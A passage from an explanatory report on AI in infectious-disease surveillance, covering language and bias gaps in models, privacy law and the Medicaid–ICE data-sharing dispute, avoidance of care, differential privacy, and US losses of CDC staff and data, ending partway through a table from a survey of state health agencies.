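Results for European languages are mixed. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues gave six models the same 30 patient cases in English and Polish. GPT-5 scored about 19 out of 24 in both languages, while Qwen2.5 scored 6.73 points lower in Polish than in English. Bielik, a model built for Polish, also had almost no gap, but it scored only about 11 in each language. *Prompting language influences diagnostic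 reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) tested models on 180 cases and found that they reasoned and diagnosed less well in French than in English.

*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* found steady results across 4,917 cases in ten languages, none of them African. The researchers built the cases from standard medical terms and templates, so the text was much tidier than a doctor's note.

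Surveillance is often an easier task for a model than diagnosis because the answer is already in the text. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* tested models on notes from Japanese primary care. A downloadable model trained on only 500 notes reached an F1 score of 91%, about the same as a commercial model without that training. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that downloadable models reading tumour reports in English, Dutch and Czech agreed with human readers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Results could be very different for clinic notes in Swahili or Zulu, so a department that receives such notes needs to run its own test.

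Models can also perform unevenly within one language. According to *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026), doctors' notes about patients who don't speak English contain fewer proper nouns and simpler words than notes about English speakers. If the missing proper nouns include the places a patient has visited, a program that searches the notes for imported infections will find less evidence of them.

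Researchers can test a model for unequal treatment by changing one detail in a record and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did this with race, language, insurance and housing, and counted how often the model's urgency rating changed. In one set of results, the rating changed in 3% to 5% of records, whichever race the researchers entered. In another, it changed in 19% of records when they entered "Non-Hispanic Black", and also in 19% when they stated that the patient spoke English. The ratings were unstable in general, which makes a model unsafe for a different reason than racial bias. An audit that altered only the records of Black patients would have missed this.

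*EarlyDx* (2026) found that models worked out diagnoses from emergency records roughly equally well across race, sex and language. The largest reported gap between racial groups was 6.7 points of F1 score, which could be due to chance because some groups were small. All the patients had been admitted to hospital, so the result doesn't cover people who were sent home or never came in.

### Can AI reduce the bias?

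AI could also extend surveillance to people it has missed. EIOS can now transcribe local radio, and a department that has never had a Wolof reader would gain from a model that catches most Wolof reports, even if the model does better in English. Often, nobody would otherwise read such reports at all. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) tested four leading models on translating medical text into eight languages and found that they preserved the meaning about as well in languages with little online text as in widely used ones.

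But that study relied on automatic measures of similarity, and a translation can be very similar to the original and still turn thirteen patients into fifteen. Translation also can't help where nobody has reported the illness, and estimating the race of patients whose infections a laboratory has found doesn't reveal the infections that no laboratory found. The case for AI is therefore strongest where information exists and nobody has had time to read it.

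### Choosing a remedy

Departments have several ways to reduce bias, and each works on a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup audit | A model that misses more cases in one group | Complete group fields and enough confirmed cases |
| Reweighting | Groups that appear too rarely in the data | A good estimate of how rarely they appear |
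| Added sampling | Unknown ascertainment and the feedback loop | Money for tests, and people willing to take them |
| Community reporting | Illness among people who avoid or can't reach clinics | Trusted local contacts and staff to follow up |

A subgroup audit is usually the cheapest first step, but it can miss differences in small groups. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 confirmed cases in each group. A department that also wants to check combinations, such as older non-white patients, needs about 200 for each combination. The confirmed cases should come from a source other than the system being audited, or the audit will miss the same people the system misses.

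Reweighting takes little work once a department knows its ascertainment. In the example, each record from South would count as four infections and each record from North as about 1.7. Every error in South's records would also count four times. The method assumes that people who seek care resemble those who don't. If older people in South never visit a clinic, reweighting can't include them because they have no records to weight.

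Testing randomly chosen residents costs more, but it can show whether the pattern in the data is real. Suppose North and South each have 20,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are infected, and the department tests 400 randomly chosen people in each district. It would expect about 20 positive tests in each, too few to measure the level of infection precisely but enough to show that North is unlikely to have 2.4 times as much disease as South. Sending even one of the ten testing teams to randomly chosen places each month would weaken the feedback loop, because the department would no longer use recorded cases to decide where every team goes.

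Community reporting can reach people whom the other methods miss, including those who avoid clinics for fear that someone will share their data. Teachers, pharmacists and religious leaders may hear about an illness before any doctor does, and a community leader alerted Ugandan officials to Ebola. These reports can't show how common a disease is, since some communities report far more than others. They also stop coming if nobody responds, so a department should set aside staff time for follow-up before asking for reports.

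Until it gets better data, a department can at least show where it has too little. Ganser and colleagues suggest warning users when an alert is based on very few reports. A warning is even more important when there is no alert, because on most maps a district with few records looks the same as one with little disease. Marking South as "too little data to tell" would give officials a reason to send one of the testing teams there.

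## What happens to privacy and public trust?

Health departments can find missed patients by collecting more data, but people who fear how officials will use those data may stay away from clinics and testing teams. The law lets departments receive names and diagnoses without patients' consent because departments need this information to control disease. AI makes it easier to combine such records and use them for other purposes. In the United States, immigration authorities have obtained health-insurance data on millions of people since 2025. Hospital visits by some immigrant groups have also fallen, though at least part of the decline came before the data sharing became public.

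### Why departments don't need consent

When a laboratory confirms a case of measles, a nurse needs the patient's name and phone number to find out who else might catch it. If patients could refuse, the nurse would miss some of those contacts, and the official count would leave out everyone who said no.

In the United States, the main privacy rules for medical records come from HIPAA, a 1996 law. HHS explains that doctors, hospitals and insurers may give identifiable records to a public-health authority without the patient's permission if the law allows that authority to collect them to prevent or control disease. A company working under contract for a health agency also counts as a public-health authority.

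When hospitals share patient records with a health department, the main limit under HIPAA is that they should disclose only the minimum necessary. But a hospital may rely on the department's own judgement of what it needs, and the limit doesn't apply to reports that another law requires, which include most reports of notifiable diseases. HIPAA also mainly governs whoever hands over the record. Once the department has it, other federal and state laws usually determine who can see it next.

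European law bans the processing of health data, with some exceptions. One of them, in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, covers public health, including serious cross-border threats. It requires an EU or national law with specific safeguards, particularly professional secrecy. An explanatory note to the European law, which VeraSafe reproduces, adds that this exception should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes. The note doesn't mention the police or immigration authorities, so their access depends on other laws.

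A newer EU regulation, the European Health Data Space, sets rules for reusing medical records in research, policy-making and official statistics. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the regulation forbids using the data for decisions that harm people because of their health. People can opt out of reuse, but countries may make exceptions where the public interest is strong, so opting out won't necessarily keep someone's record out of disease surveillance.

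The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for most disease-surveillance tools. Its list of high-risk uses includes programs that triage emergency patients or decide who qualifies for public benefits, but not disease surveillance. A program that counts fevers across a region would normally avoid the strictest duties unless it also decided which patients a hospital treats first. Those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028.

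### How three ordinary facts identify a patient

Removing names from a record often isn't enough to hide whose it is. Suppose a postcode has 10,000 residents, of whom 120 are 43 years old, and there are four emergency visits a year for every ten residents. The 43-year-olds then make 48 visits a year, or about 0.13 a day. If one of them went to hospital on March 3, there is roughly an 88% chance that no other 43-year-old from the postcode did. A neighbour who saw the ambulance and knew the patient's age could find the record and read the diagnosis, even in a file that identifies patients only by postcode, age and visit date.

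Less precise data would make it harder for the neighbour to identify the patient's record. If the file gave a ten-year age band and the week of the visit, about ten records would match the patient. The neighbour would still learn the diagnosis if all ten records had the same one. The department would also no longer be able to see on which day visits began to rise.

AI adds to the risk because it can read text. A department might delete the name from a doctor's note but leave in the details that the patient keeps goal for the town's women's team and came back from Foshan on Tuesday. Searching thousands of notes for such clues used to take a person weeks, but a language model can do it cheaply.

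AI also makes it easier to link records from different sources. Hubei's platform could identify five pupils with influenza as classmates because it also had education data. The same links could show an official which families a sick child had visited, or where the child's parents work. Once records are in one searchable system, officials may need only a new query to use them for another purpose.

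### Medicaid data and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. States send enrollees' records to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. CMS used to promise on its website not to use enrollees' immigration status for immigration enforcement. In July 2025 it agreed to give selected staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) direct access to a national Medicaid database. The agreement listed names, addresses, Social Security numbers, phone numbers, ethnicity and race, and did not limit access to noncitizens' records, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026).

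Fortune (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reported that ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, uses Medicaid data to map people whom ICE may want to deport and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address.

California and other states sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, temporarily blocked the use of the states' data. He did not find it categorically unlawful for immigration authorities to get data from health agencies, but he noted that CMS appeared to have given ICE unlimited access to information on every Medicaid patient, including citizens (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025)).

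The judge allowed some sharing that December, after the agencies had explained their new policy. Federal law entitles immigration authorities to information about noncitizens' identity and location, and the judge found that HIPAA's regulations permit disclosure for law enforcement. But the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) limited what CMS could share from the 22 states to immigration status, address, phone number, birth date and Medicaid number, and only for people not lawfully in the country. CMS could not share their data unless it could separate it from everyone else's.

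It may be impossible to tell who in the database lacks legal status. KFF points out that the version available to researchers has no field for people without legal status. The closest category, people eligible only for emergency care, also includes some lawful immigrants.

In January 2026 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including lawful residents, and ICE passed it to Palantir. A judge paused the sharing in late May, but CMS then sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted that copy, and a day later found that half a dozen users still had the January version. An ICE official told the court the agency could not be sure it had found every copy, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data.

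On September 3, 2026, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The judge left the states and the federal government to negotiate over the data of people with temporary protection from deportation, including those who came to the country as children. The limits are preliminary and apply only to the 22 states. In a separate New York case, a judge refused to block a plan to give immigration authorities and other agencies information about recipients of federal aid, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

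These records all come from insurance, and the lawsuit does not concern the disease reports that doctors send to health departments. But patients may not know the difference, and HIPAA protects disease reports less than officials sometimes suggest. Clay Jenkins, the head of Dallas County's government, told Axios (2026) that federal privacy laws prevent the county from sharing residents' health information with the federal government. But HIPAA has an exception for law enforcement, as the California ruling shows. A county may still have good grounds to refuse, because the exception has conditions and the case concerned a federal agency.

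Police have also used data collected specifically to control a disease. Singapore's government had said it would use its COVID-19 contact-tracing app only for tracing contacts, but admitted in January 2021 that police could use the data in criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted police use of the data to serious crimes such as murder.

### Have people stopped seeking care?

The best hospital evidence comes from Massachusetts. *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients* (Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to five emergency departments in the 24 weeks before and after January 21, 2025. The new administration had just ended limits on immigration arrests at places such as hospitals. Among patients who had no recorded insurance or had a limited state insurance plan that undocumented patients can use, visits fell by 11.2% for adults and 13.4%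 for children. Visits by everyone else rose slightly.

Those 24 weeks ended on July 7, 2025, so most of them came before the first reports that CMS had shared data with immigration authorities. If fear caused the decline, it was therefore fear of enforcement in general. Some patients may have left the area, and the plan also covers some lawful immigrants.

Other studies and official figures give a mixed picture.

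| Place and period | Change | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hospitals, November 2024 to August 2025 | Visits by undocumented patients fell 32% | Hospitals ask patients about their status, and more patients may have declined to answer |
| Dallas health department clinics, August 2024 to August 2025 | Back-to-school vaccinations of Hispanic children fell from 11,500 to nearly 5,800 | Vaccinations fell in other groups too |
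| A public health system in California, first half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | Total outpatient visits did not change, but likely undocumented patients used more telehealth | The researchers guessed status from language and missing Social Security numbers |
| California's Medicaid programme, July to December 2025 | Enrolment in a group made up mainly of undocumented adults fell by about 70,000 | Enrolment was falling in other groups, and the state planned to freeze new enrolment |

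The Texas figures come from The Texas Tribune (2026). Outreach workers in Dallas repeatedly heard from patients that fear of ICE was keeping them away, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). The outpatient study, *Changes in Outpatient and Telehealth Visits Among Undocumented Patients*, suggests that some people changed how they saw a doctor instead of giving up care. Likely undocumented patients completed in-person visits at a rate 12% lower in March 2025 than a year earlier, and 7% lower in June.

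UCLA LPPI's *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* attributed 48% of the enrolment decline to the general trend and up to 20% to arrests. The remaining third, about 22,900 people, is consistent with fear, but the researchers got that figure by subtraction, so it also includes any other cause they could not measure.

In a 2025 poll of immigrants by KFF and the New York Times, 51% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. About 14% said they or a relative had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration worries. Among those likely to be undocumented, the share was 48%.

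These answers don't show how many people would accept a health department using AI to search their records for signs of outbreaks. Many people already give health details to chatbots voluntarily when they expect to benefit. Acceptance of surveillance probably depends more on who receives the data and what they are allowed to do with it than on whether the software uses AI.

### How avoidance hides an outbreak

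In the earlier example, the district of South had 1,000 infections, and 25% of infected people sought care, which gave 250 recorded cases. If fear reduced that share to 20% while infections rose to 1,250, the department would still record 250 cases, and its chart would stay flat even though infections had grown by a quarter.

The usual checks for missing data would not reveal this. In the Massachusetts study, the five emergency departments recorded 178,697 visits before January 21 and 178,946 afterwards, so their files would have looked complete. Sorting patients by language would not have helped much either, because although visits by Portuguese speakers fell by 17%, visits by Spanish speakers fell by less than 2%.

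Collecting immigration status would make the gap easier to see, but it would also create a list that other agencies might want. *Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* (2026) calls the lack of this data a central obstacle to monitoring immigrants' health. Salhi and colleagues think hospitals are right not to record immigration status. For outbreak detection, wastewater testing is a safer way to check for missed infections because it doesn't identify who is ill.

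Mobile testing teams can test only the people who come to them. Between March 2024 and April 2025, about 65 US dairy and poultry workers tested positive for bird flu, and studies found signs of past infection in others who had not been tested. Salvador Sandoval, a doctor recently retired from a California county health department, said farmworkers now "see a mobile testing unit and think it's Border Patrol" (Healthbeat's *Trump's immigration tactics obstruct efforts to avert bird flu pandemic, researchers say* (2025)). Outreach groups had also met workers at food distributions, but attendance was falling. Health officials watch bird flu partly because it could start a pandemic, so losing contact with the people most exposed to it could delay a warning for everyone.

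Jordan Herring, a Stanford researcher, told Tradeoffs (2026) that sharing Medicaid data could harm trust for generations, much as the Tuskegee study has. In that study, which began in 1932, US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Even if a department quickly changes its data policy, patients have little reason to believe a new promise after the government has broken the last one.

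### Is scanning social media a form of surveillance?

News scanners don't need patient records, but they raise a privacy dispute of their own. EIOS, which WHO developed to find outbreaks in public reports, scans social media as well as news. WHO argues that this material is already public and that the system is meant to detect events, not people. An officer who learns that thirteen people in a mining town have a fever doesn't need the username of the person who posted it. Public sources can also reveal an outbreak that a government would prefer to hide.

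Critics object that someone who tells friends about a fever doesn't expect an international agency to translate, store and map the post. Officials could never read everything people wrote, but AI brings them much closer to doing so, and people who know that officials are reading may say less. Critics worry more that monitoring illness can turn into monitoring opinion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO sorted public posts by topic to learn what people were asking and which false claims were spreading. In 2024, countries amended the International Health Regulations to make addressing misinformation one of the capacities each country should have. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned that they opened the door to propaganda and censorship.

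WHO has the better argument on outbreak detection, provided the system discards information about who wrote a post. The critics' argument is stronger when officials track opinions. A department that learns from posts that parents fear a vaccine can answer their questions, but an official could also use those posts to press a platform to remove them. The Medicaid case shows that the government can reverse a promise about how it will use data.

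Departments could keep the two kinds of monitoring separate, publish their search terms and delete usernames as soon as posts arrive. But without a username, an investigator may have no way to contact the only person who reported a suspected poisoning.

### What safeguards cost in accuracy

Sending records to an outside AI service creates another copy. The service may keep it in logs or backups, and company staff may read some of it when they investigate a fault. A contract can ban the company from training its models on the records and set a deadline for deleting them. A health worker who pastes a patient's note into a personal chatbot account has no such contract. Even with a contract, deletion is hard to confirm. When the states asked how federal officials knew that Palantir had purged the Medicaid file, the officials replied that it had been sent in a Microsoft Teams chat and deleted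 from there.

Departments can reduce these risks in several ways, most of which make the data less useful.

| Safeguard | What the department does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Collects only the fields it needs | Patterns in the other fields, such as jobs or recent travel |
| Aggregation | Releases totals for larger areas or longer periods, and hides small counts | Small or brief outbreaks in the released data |
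| Local models | Runs the AI on its own computers | Some accuracy, especially in languages with little online text |
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise to the figures it releases | Reliable small counts |
| Access logs | Records who opened which data | No accuracy, but staff have to check the logs |

The UK Health Security Agency's tests showed that local models can be used with very little loss of accuracy. But in languages such as Swahili and Zulu, some local models have much larger performance gaps than the leading commercial models. A department that keeps all its records on site may therefore better protect the privacy of patients who use these languages but interpret their notes less accurately.

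Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a department publishes. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a parameter that sets the limit. For a simple count, a common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 ÷ ε. If ε is 0.5, the maximum factor is about 1.65 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.8.

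Noise of that size is usually less than 1% of the total for a city with 400 cases, but it can hide a rise in cases at a small clinic. If a clinic expects 4 cases, with a standard deviation of 2, and sees 12, the exact count is four standard deviations above normal. The noise raises the standard deviation to about 3.5, so the same rise is only 2.3 standard deviations and would typically fall below an alarm threshold of three.

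The protection also weakens as a department publishes more. If one visit appears in ten tables, each with an ε of 0.5, the combined ε is 5 and the factor rises to about 148, which is hardly a limit.

A department can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by running its detector on the exact counts and adding noise only to what it publishes. Its own alarms stay as accurate as before, but researchers and neighbouring departments get less reliable figures. The department also still holds the exact records, and noise in the published tables can't protect those from a court order or another agency's demand. The only sure protection is to delete identifying details once investigators no longer need them, but nobody can then link an old case to a new outbreak.

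## Can AI make up for lost staff and lost federal data?

AI can do some routine work for health departments that have lost staff, but it can't replace data that nobody collects any more. The United States has lost both public-health staff and federal data since early 2025. Several states now use AI news scanners to make up for some of the federal information they used to get, though the director of one scanner says it can't replace the information that came from WHO. Departments that depend on outside companies can also lose data when a contract ends, which has already happened in US wastewater monitoring.

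### Fewer people at CDC

CDC had 12,705 civil servants in March 2025. By May 2026, 3,539 of them were gone and another 271 were on paid leave and barred from their regular duties, for a combined loss of 30%. These figures come from a union-backed analysis reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*.

CDC has replaced few of the 3,810 workers it lost. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reports 95 new hires from January to July 2026, or about one for every 40 workers lost. The union puts the ratio at about one to six, but it counts only the people the agency laid off or put on leave. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees CDC, replied that the agency was hiring strategically and still meeting its critical responsibilities.

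Congress has protected CDC's budget better than its staff. The White House proposed cutting the budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress chose smaller cuts. The administration asked for deep cuts to HHS again for 2027, and Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to refuse again. But the union counts about 50 CDC programmes that have money from Congress and hardly any staff. Most of those it names deal with chronic disease, injuries or maternal health, not outbreaks.

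Outbreak surveillance has shrunk too. In 2025 FoodNet, a federal network that tracks foodborne disease, cut the number of germs it monitors from eight to two. It dropped the parasite that causes cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness (Carter, 2026, *Jon Ossoff rips RFK Jr. for scaling back of cyclosporiasis tracking program*). In September 2025 HHS indefinitely paused a CDC project that would have published real-time data on 127 notifiable diseases. The team had already asked for approval to launch it, according to Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025), so better software would not have helped.

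The cuts also reach local departments, because CDC passes much of its money on to them. The physician Céline Gounder told CBS News in 2025 that CDC money makes up 90% of some departments' budgets.

CDC can still run a national investigation. It coordinated the jalapeño investigation in the summer of 2026, after most of these losses.

### Databases that stopped updating

Jacobs, Booth and colleagues reviewed 1,359 public CDC databases and focused on the 82 that CDC had been updating at least once a month. On October 28, 2025, 44 of those were current and updates to the other 38 had stopped without explanation, according to AJMC's *Unexplained Pauses Hit Nearly Half of Monthly-Updated CDC Databases, Raising Transparency Concerns* (2026). The federal government was shut down that day, but the shutdown can't explain most of the pauses, since 34 of the 38 had begun at least six months earlier.

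Of the 38 paused databases, 33 covered vaccination, four covered respiratory disease and one covered drug overdose deaths. None of the 44 current databases covered vaccination, and 38 covered other aspects of infectious disease. CDC had therefore kept most of its frequently updated infectious-disease data current, while much of its vaccination data went out of date.

Only one of the 38 had resumed by December 2. Janet Freilich, one of the researchers, later said that some others had started again, according to Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*. The researchers could not determine why the updates stopped, but suggested staff losses, budget cuts and policy changes as possible causes. An HHS spokesperson attributed changes in update schedules to routine data management and denied any political direction, but did not answer questions about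 the vaccine data.

Vaccination data show officials where a disease could spread before anyone there is ill. During the 2025 measles outbreak in Texas, current data helped experts increase vaccination, according to an editorial described in HealthDay's *Breakdown In Federal Health Tracking Leaves U.S. Vulnerable To Outbreaks, Pandemics* (2026). Measles has since become much more common. More than 8,000 people in the United States caught it in two years, and the country lost its measles elimination status in November 2026 (Maxmen, 2026, *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say*). A model could estimate current vaccination rates from old ones, but it would probably miss the sudden local drops that officials most need to know about.

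### What states could do during the shutdown

The shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and halted CDC's dashboards and expert analysis just as the respiratory season began. Its effects varied a lot between states. The table draws on States Newsroom's *Shutdown leaves gaps in states’ health data, possibly endangering lives* (2025).

| State | What it lost | What it still had |
|---|---|---|
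| Georgia | Its usual flu report, and data from hospitals that report directly to CDC | Its own emergency-visit and wastewater data |
| Texas | Federal data on new COVID-19 and RSV deaths | Its own data for most measures |
| North Carolina | CDC's guidance and national wastewater dashboard | Its own wastewater data, with help from a university to interpret them |
| Washington | CDC's display of its wastewater data alongside national and regional trends | Its own wastewater dashboard |

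Texas did well because it collects most of its own data. Georgia's health department started work on a flu report using only state data, but no software could have supplied the missing data from hospitals that reported only to CDC.

AI could help some departments with a different problem. Ericka McGowan, of the association for state health officials, pointed out that many local departments collect data but rely on CDC for the expertise to analyse them. A language model can write the code for a chart or a nowcast and explain the result. Someone at the department would still have to notice mistakes, such as an apparent fall in cases caused by a late file.

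### How states are filling the gaps

Massachusetts uses BEACON, the Boston University news scanner, to follow bird flu nearby and diseases such as Ebola abroad. Illinois uses BlueDot and a weekly report on outbreaks from Brown University's Pandemic Center. The state's health director, Sameer Vohra, worries about infected travellers arriving at Chicago's O'Hare airport, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Health Cuts Leave States with Gaping Holes in Disease Surveillance*.

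Robert Goldstein, the Massachusetts health director, called BEACON a "great way to get data", especially from countries with poor relations with the United States. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs the centre that runs BEACON, cautioned that it can't reproduce the information WHO gets from its 194 member countries. Bhadelia said the US withdrawal from WHO has also cut CDC staff off from their counterparts there.

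In the German evaluation of EIOS, a fifth of the signals came through restricted official channels or emails, which gives a rough idea of how much a scanner misses. A state that relies on public reports alone might hear about such events later or not at all.

Vohra was also concerned about coordination. He said the country has 50 very different states and nobody with "the jurisdictional authority and ability to bring people together quickly". Software can put the data from all 50 on one map, but it can't decide which state leads an investigation or require a state to share its data.

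To coordinate on their own, states formed the West Coast Health Alliance and the Northeast Public Health Collaborative in 2025, and 15 governors created the Governors Public Health Alliance. Their best-documented work so far is on vaccine recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own childhood vaccine schedule, which 12 medical societies endorsed. Sharing data and planning responses together could save states staff time, but none of the state alliances has rebuilt the paused CDC databases.

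Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Brown centre, called the alliances a generally positive step but said they won't replace what CDC once did. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in the first Trump administration, asked whom people would turn to in another pandemic if they trusted no central authority. Robert Hopkins, of the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases, told HealthDay that a full takeover by states or medical societies would be extremely challenging, partly because state departments have also lost federal money.

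### The case for using AI anyway

Jay Varma, a physician who led infectious-disease programmes at New York City's health department, argues that departments should use AI because they are losing money and staff. He writes in Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful* that even well-funded departments rely on slow manual work. Many laboratory reports still arrive by fax or phone. Staff remove duplicates, correct errors and call doctors or patients to fill in missing details.

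Varma proposes that AI extract results from laboratory reports, match records of the same patient and send patients online surveys about their symptoms and travel. AI agents supervised by a person could also detect when a laboratory stops reporting, send it a reminder and phone it. Staff now often discover such gaps only months later, when they review trends. AI could also produce nowcasts and forecasts for the many county departments without a modeller. Varma thinks AI could maintain performance and possibly improve it.

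Suppose a department has ten epidemiologists who work 400 hours a week in total. They spend half of that time cleaning and entering records and the other half on calls and investigations. If three of them leave, 280 hours remain. To keep 200 hours for calls and investigations, the department has to do the record work in 80 hours instead of 200. AI software could make up for the lost staff if it cut the time spent on records by 60%, counting the time staff spend checking its output.

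A 60% cut seems possible for form-filling and sorting, given how well language models do on simple extraction tasks. But the largest documented savings are often in small tasks. TowerScout's 98% cut in search time, for example, saves CDC only about seven weeks of one person's work a year. A department would need many such tools to make up for three people. The calculation also assumes that the remaining staff can do the work of those who left. If the three were the department's only Spanish-speaking interviewers, faster data entry would not replace them.

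Varma's essay proposes uses for AI but does not test them in a health department that has lost staff. The case for using AI in clerical work is still strong, because departments that can't hire may otherwise leave that work undone.

### The case against treating AI as a replacement

Cuts to health services can make AI more attractive but also less useful, because surveillance software depends on information that clinics, laboratories and investigators produce. If a county closes its clinic, fewer patients get a diagnosis, and the software has fewer cases to count. If the county also lays off its investigators, nobody is left to check the software's alarms.

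A case from Massachusetts shows why automated surveillance needs investigators. Lyme disease appeared to fall substantially between 2014 and 2024 in a program that collected health records on more than 1.2 million patients from five medical practice groups. The fall was probably not real, according to *Lyme Disease Incidence in Massachusetts, 2012-2024*. One large practice group had started a campaign to reduce Lyme diagnoses and prescriptions for patients who had a positive screening test but no positive confirmatory test. There was no such decline among patients with positive confirmatory tests.

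Software could have shown that the fall came mostly from one practice group. To find out why, somebody had to know about the campaign or ask the practice. The researchers did not interview clinicians or review individual records, so their explanation is likely but not proven. A department with no one to follow up might have reported that Lyme disease was declining.

Cuts to foreign aid can reduce what news scanners find. In 2025, the United States ended about 83% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign-aid agency, which had paid for surveillance networks, health-worker training and the transport of samples to laboratories. Mirugwe (2026), in *The cost of blind spots*, argues that USAID's closure weakened outbreak detection worldwide. That is plausible, since the delays in Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak came from missed diagnoses and from a local laboratory that had the wrong test. But nobody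 has shown that USAID's programmes would have caught that outbreak sooner.

The evidence so far supports Varma's view that AI can help with routine work, and the critics' view that it can't replace lost capacity. The states that managed best during the shutdown had their own data and staff who could interpret it. AI would have helped those staff work faster, but it would not have supplied reports from the hospitals missing from Georgia's data.

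### What happens when a contract or grant ends

Wastewater monitoring shows how quickly a health department can lose data when it doesn't control the source. As of June 2026, CDC's national network included about 1,300 sites serving 144 million people. States run most of the testing with CDC grants, and CDC pays the health company Verily to test more than 100 other sites, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

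Changing suppliers has already interrupted the data once. In 2023 CDC decided to replace Biobot with Verily, and Biobot appealed. *Detecting COVID-19 gets murkier ahead of winter months*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that a quarter of the CDC-sponsored testing sites were shut down that October while the appeal was pending. Health officials were about to enter winter with less information, even though the technology had not failed.

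Verily's contract was due to end in August 2026, but CDC said it would extend it to September 14 to allow time for a new competition. Ladyzhets (2026) warned in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* that a coming gap between contracts would further restrict the data. The national programme did not shut down, and CDC was still updating its *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) on October 9.

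Verily's sites make up about 8% of the network, so losing them would affect national estimates less than local ones. CDC added them to cover places where state programmes were weaker, and those places may have no other wastewater data. Losing the sites could also shift the national average, and a model that uses it could register that shift as a change in disease, as can happen when ten hospitals join a detector's feed.

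Grant-funded projects can end even more abruptly. In San Diego County, a group of research institutions had been testing sewage from 3.3 million residents since February 2021. The work stopped in 2025 after the federal government took back public-health funds, according to the Water Education Foundation's *DOGE cuts shut down San Diego County’s wastewater testing system*.

The national programme has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it expanded with more than $500 million in temporary COVID-19 funding. The American Society for Microbiology warned that CDC would have no money left to sustain it after September 30, 2026. The society and other groups asked Congress for at least $120 million a year, or about 83 cents for each person the network covers. A federal budget proposal would instead have cut annual funding from $125 million to $25 million, according to Maxwell School's *Larsen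 Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026). Some states have funding for longer, with Ohio covered until July 2029 and Massachusetts and Utah until July 2027. Most of the states that described their funding to The Sick Times said all of it came from CDC.

The programme also has political support. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators he wanted more wastewater monitoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). By December 1, lawmakers from both parties were backing a bill to strengthen it, according to The Sumter Item's *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (2026).

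Relying on AI suppliers carries similar risks. Varma (2025), in *How AI can help public health agencies improve screening, prevention, and treatment*, warns that public agencies may be unable to afford commercial systems unless developers create open-source models or agencies share infrastructure. A department that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business, but the department needs staff to maintain the model.

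Errors are harder to explain when the methods are secret, as outsiders found with Google Flu Trends. A department that buys alerts from a private company may have the same trouble working out why an outbreak produced no alert.

Access matters most in an emergency, when several sources can fail together. In October 2025, CDC's data were unavailable and Biobot paused its wastewater data for reasons unrelated to the shutdown. Michael Hoerger, a Tulane University researcher who used both sources, had to stop publishing state-by-state COVID-19 estimates. A second supplier helps only if it is still working when the first one stops. Departments also need some staff who can do the most urgent work by hand, though they may be tempted to cut those positions once the software works.

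## What must a health department change to use AI well?

To use AI well, a health department mostly has to change how its staff work. It needs people who can test the software on local data, check its alarms and take over when it fails. Before an outbreak, it also has to settle who makes which decisions. Few US state health agencies use AI for surveillance yet, and published research describes little practical experience that others could learn from.

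### Where agencies stand

According to *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), a survey by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, only six agencies used AI for anomaly detection, disease surveillance or prediction, and about a third of agencies used no AI.

| Answer | Agencies | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for administration | 13 | 30% |
| Uses AI to write reports and other content | 13 | 30% |
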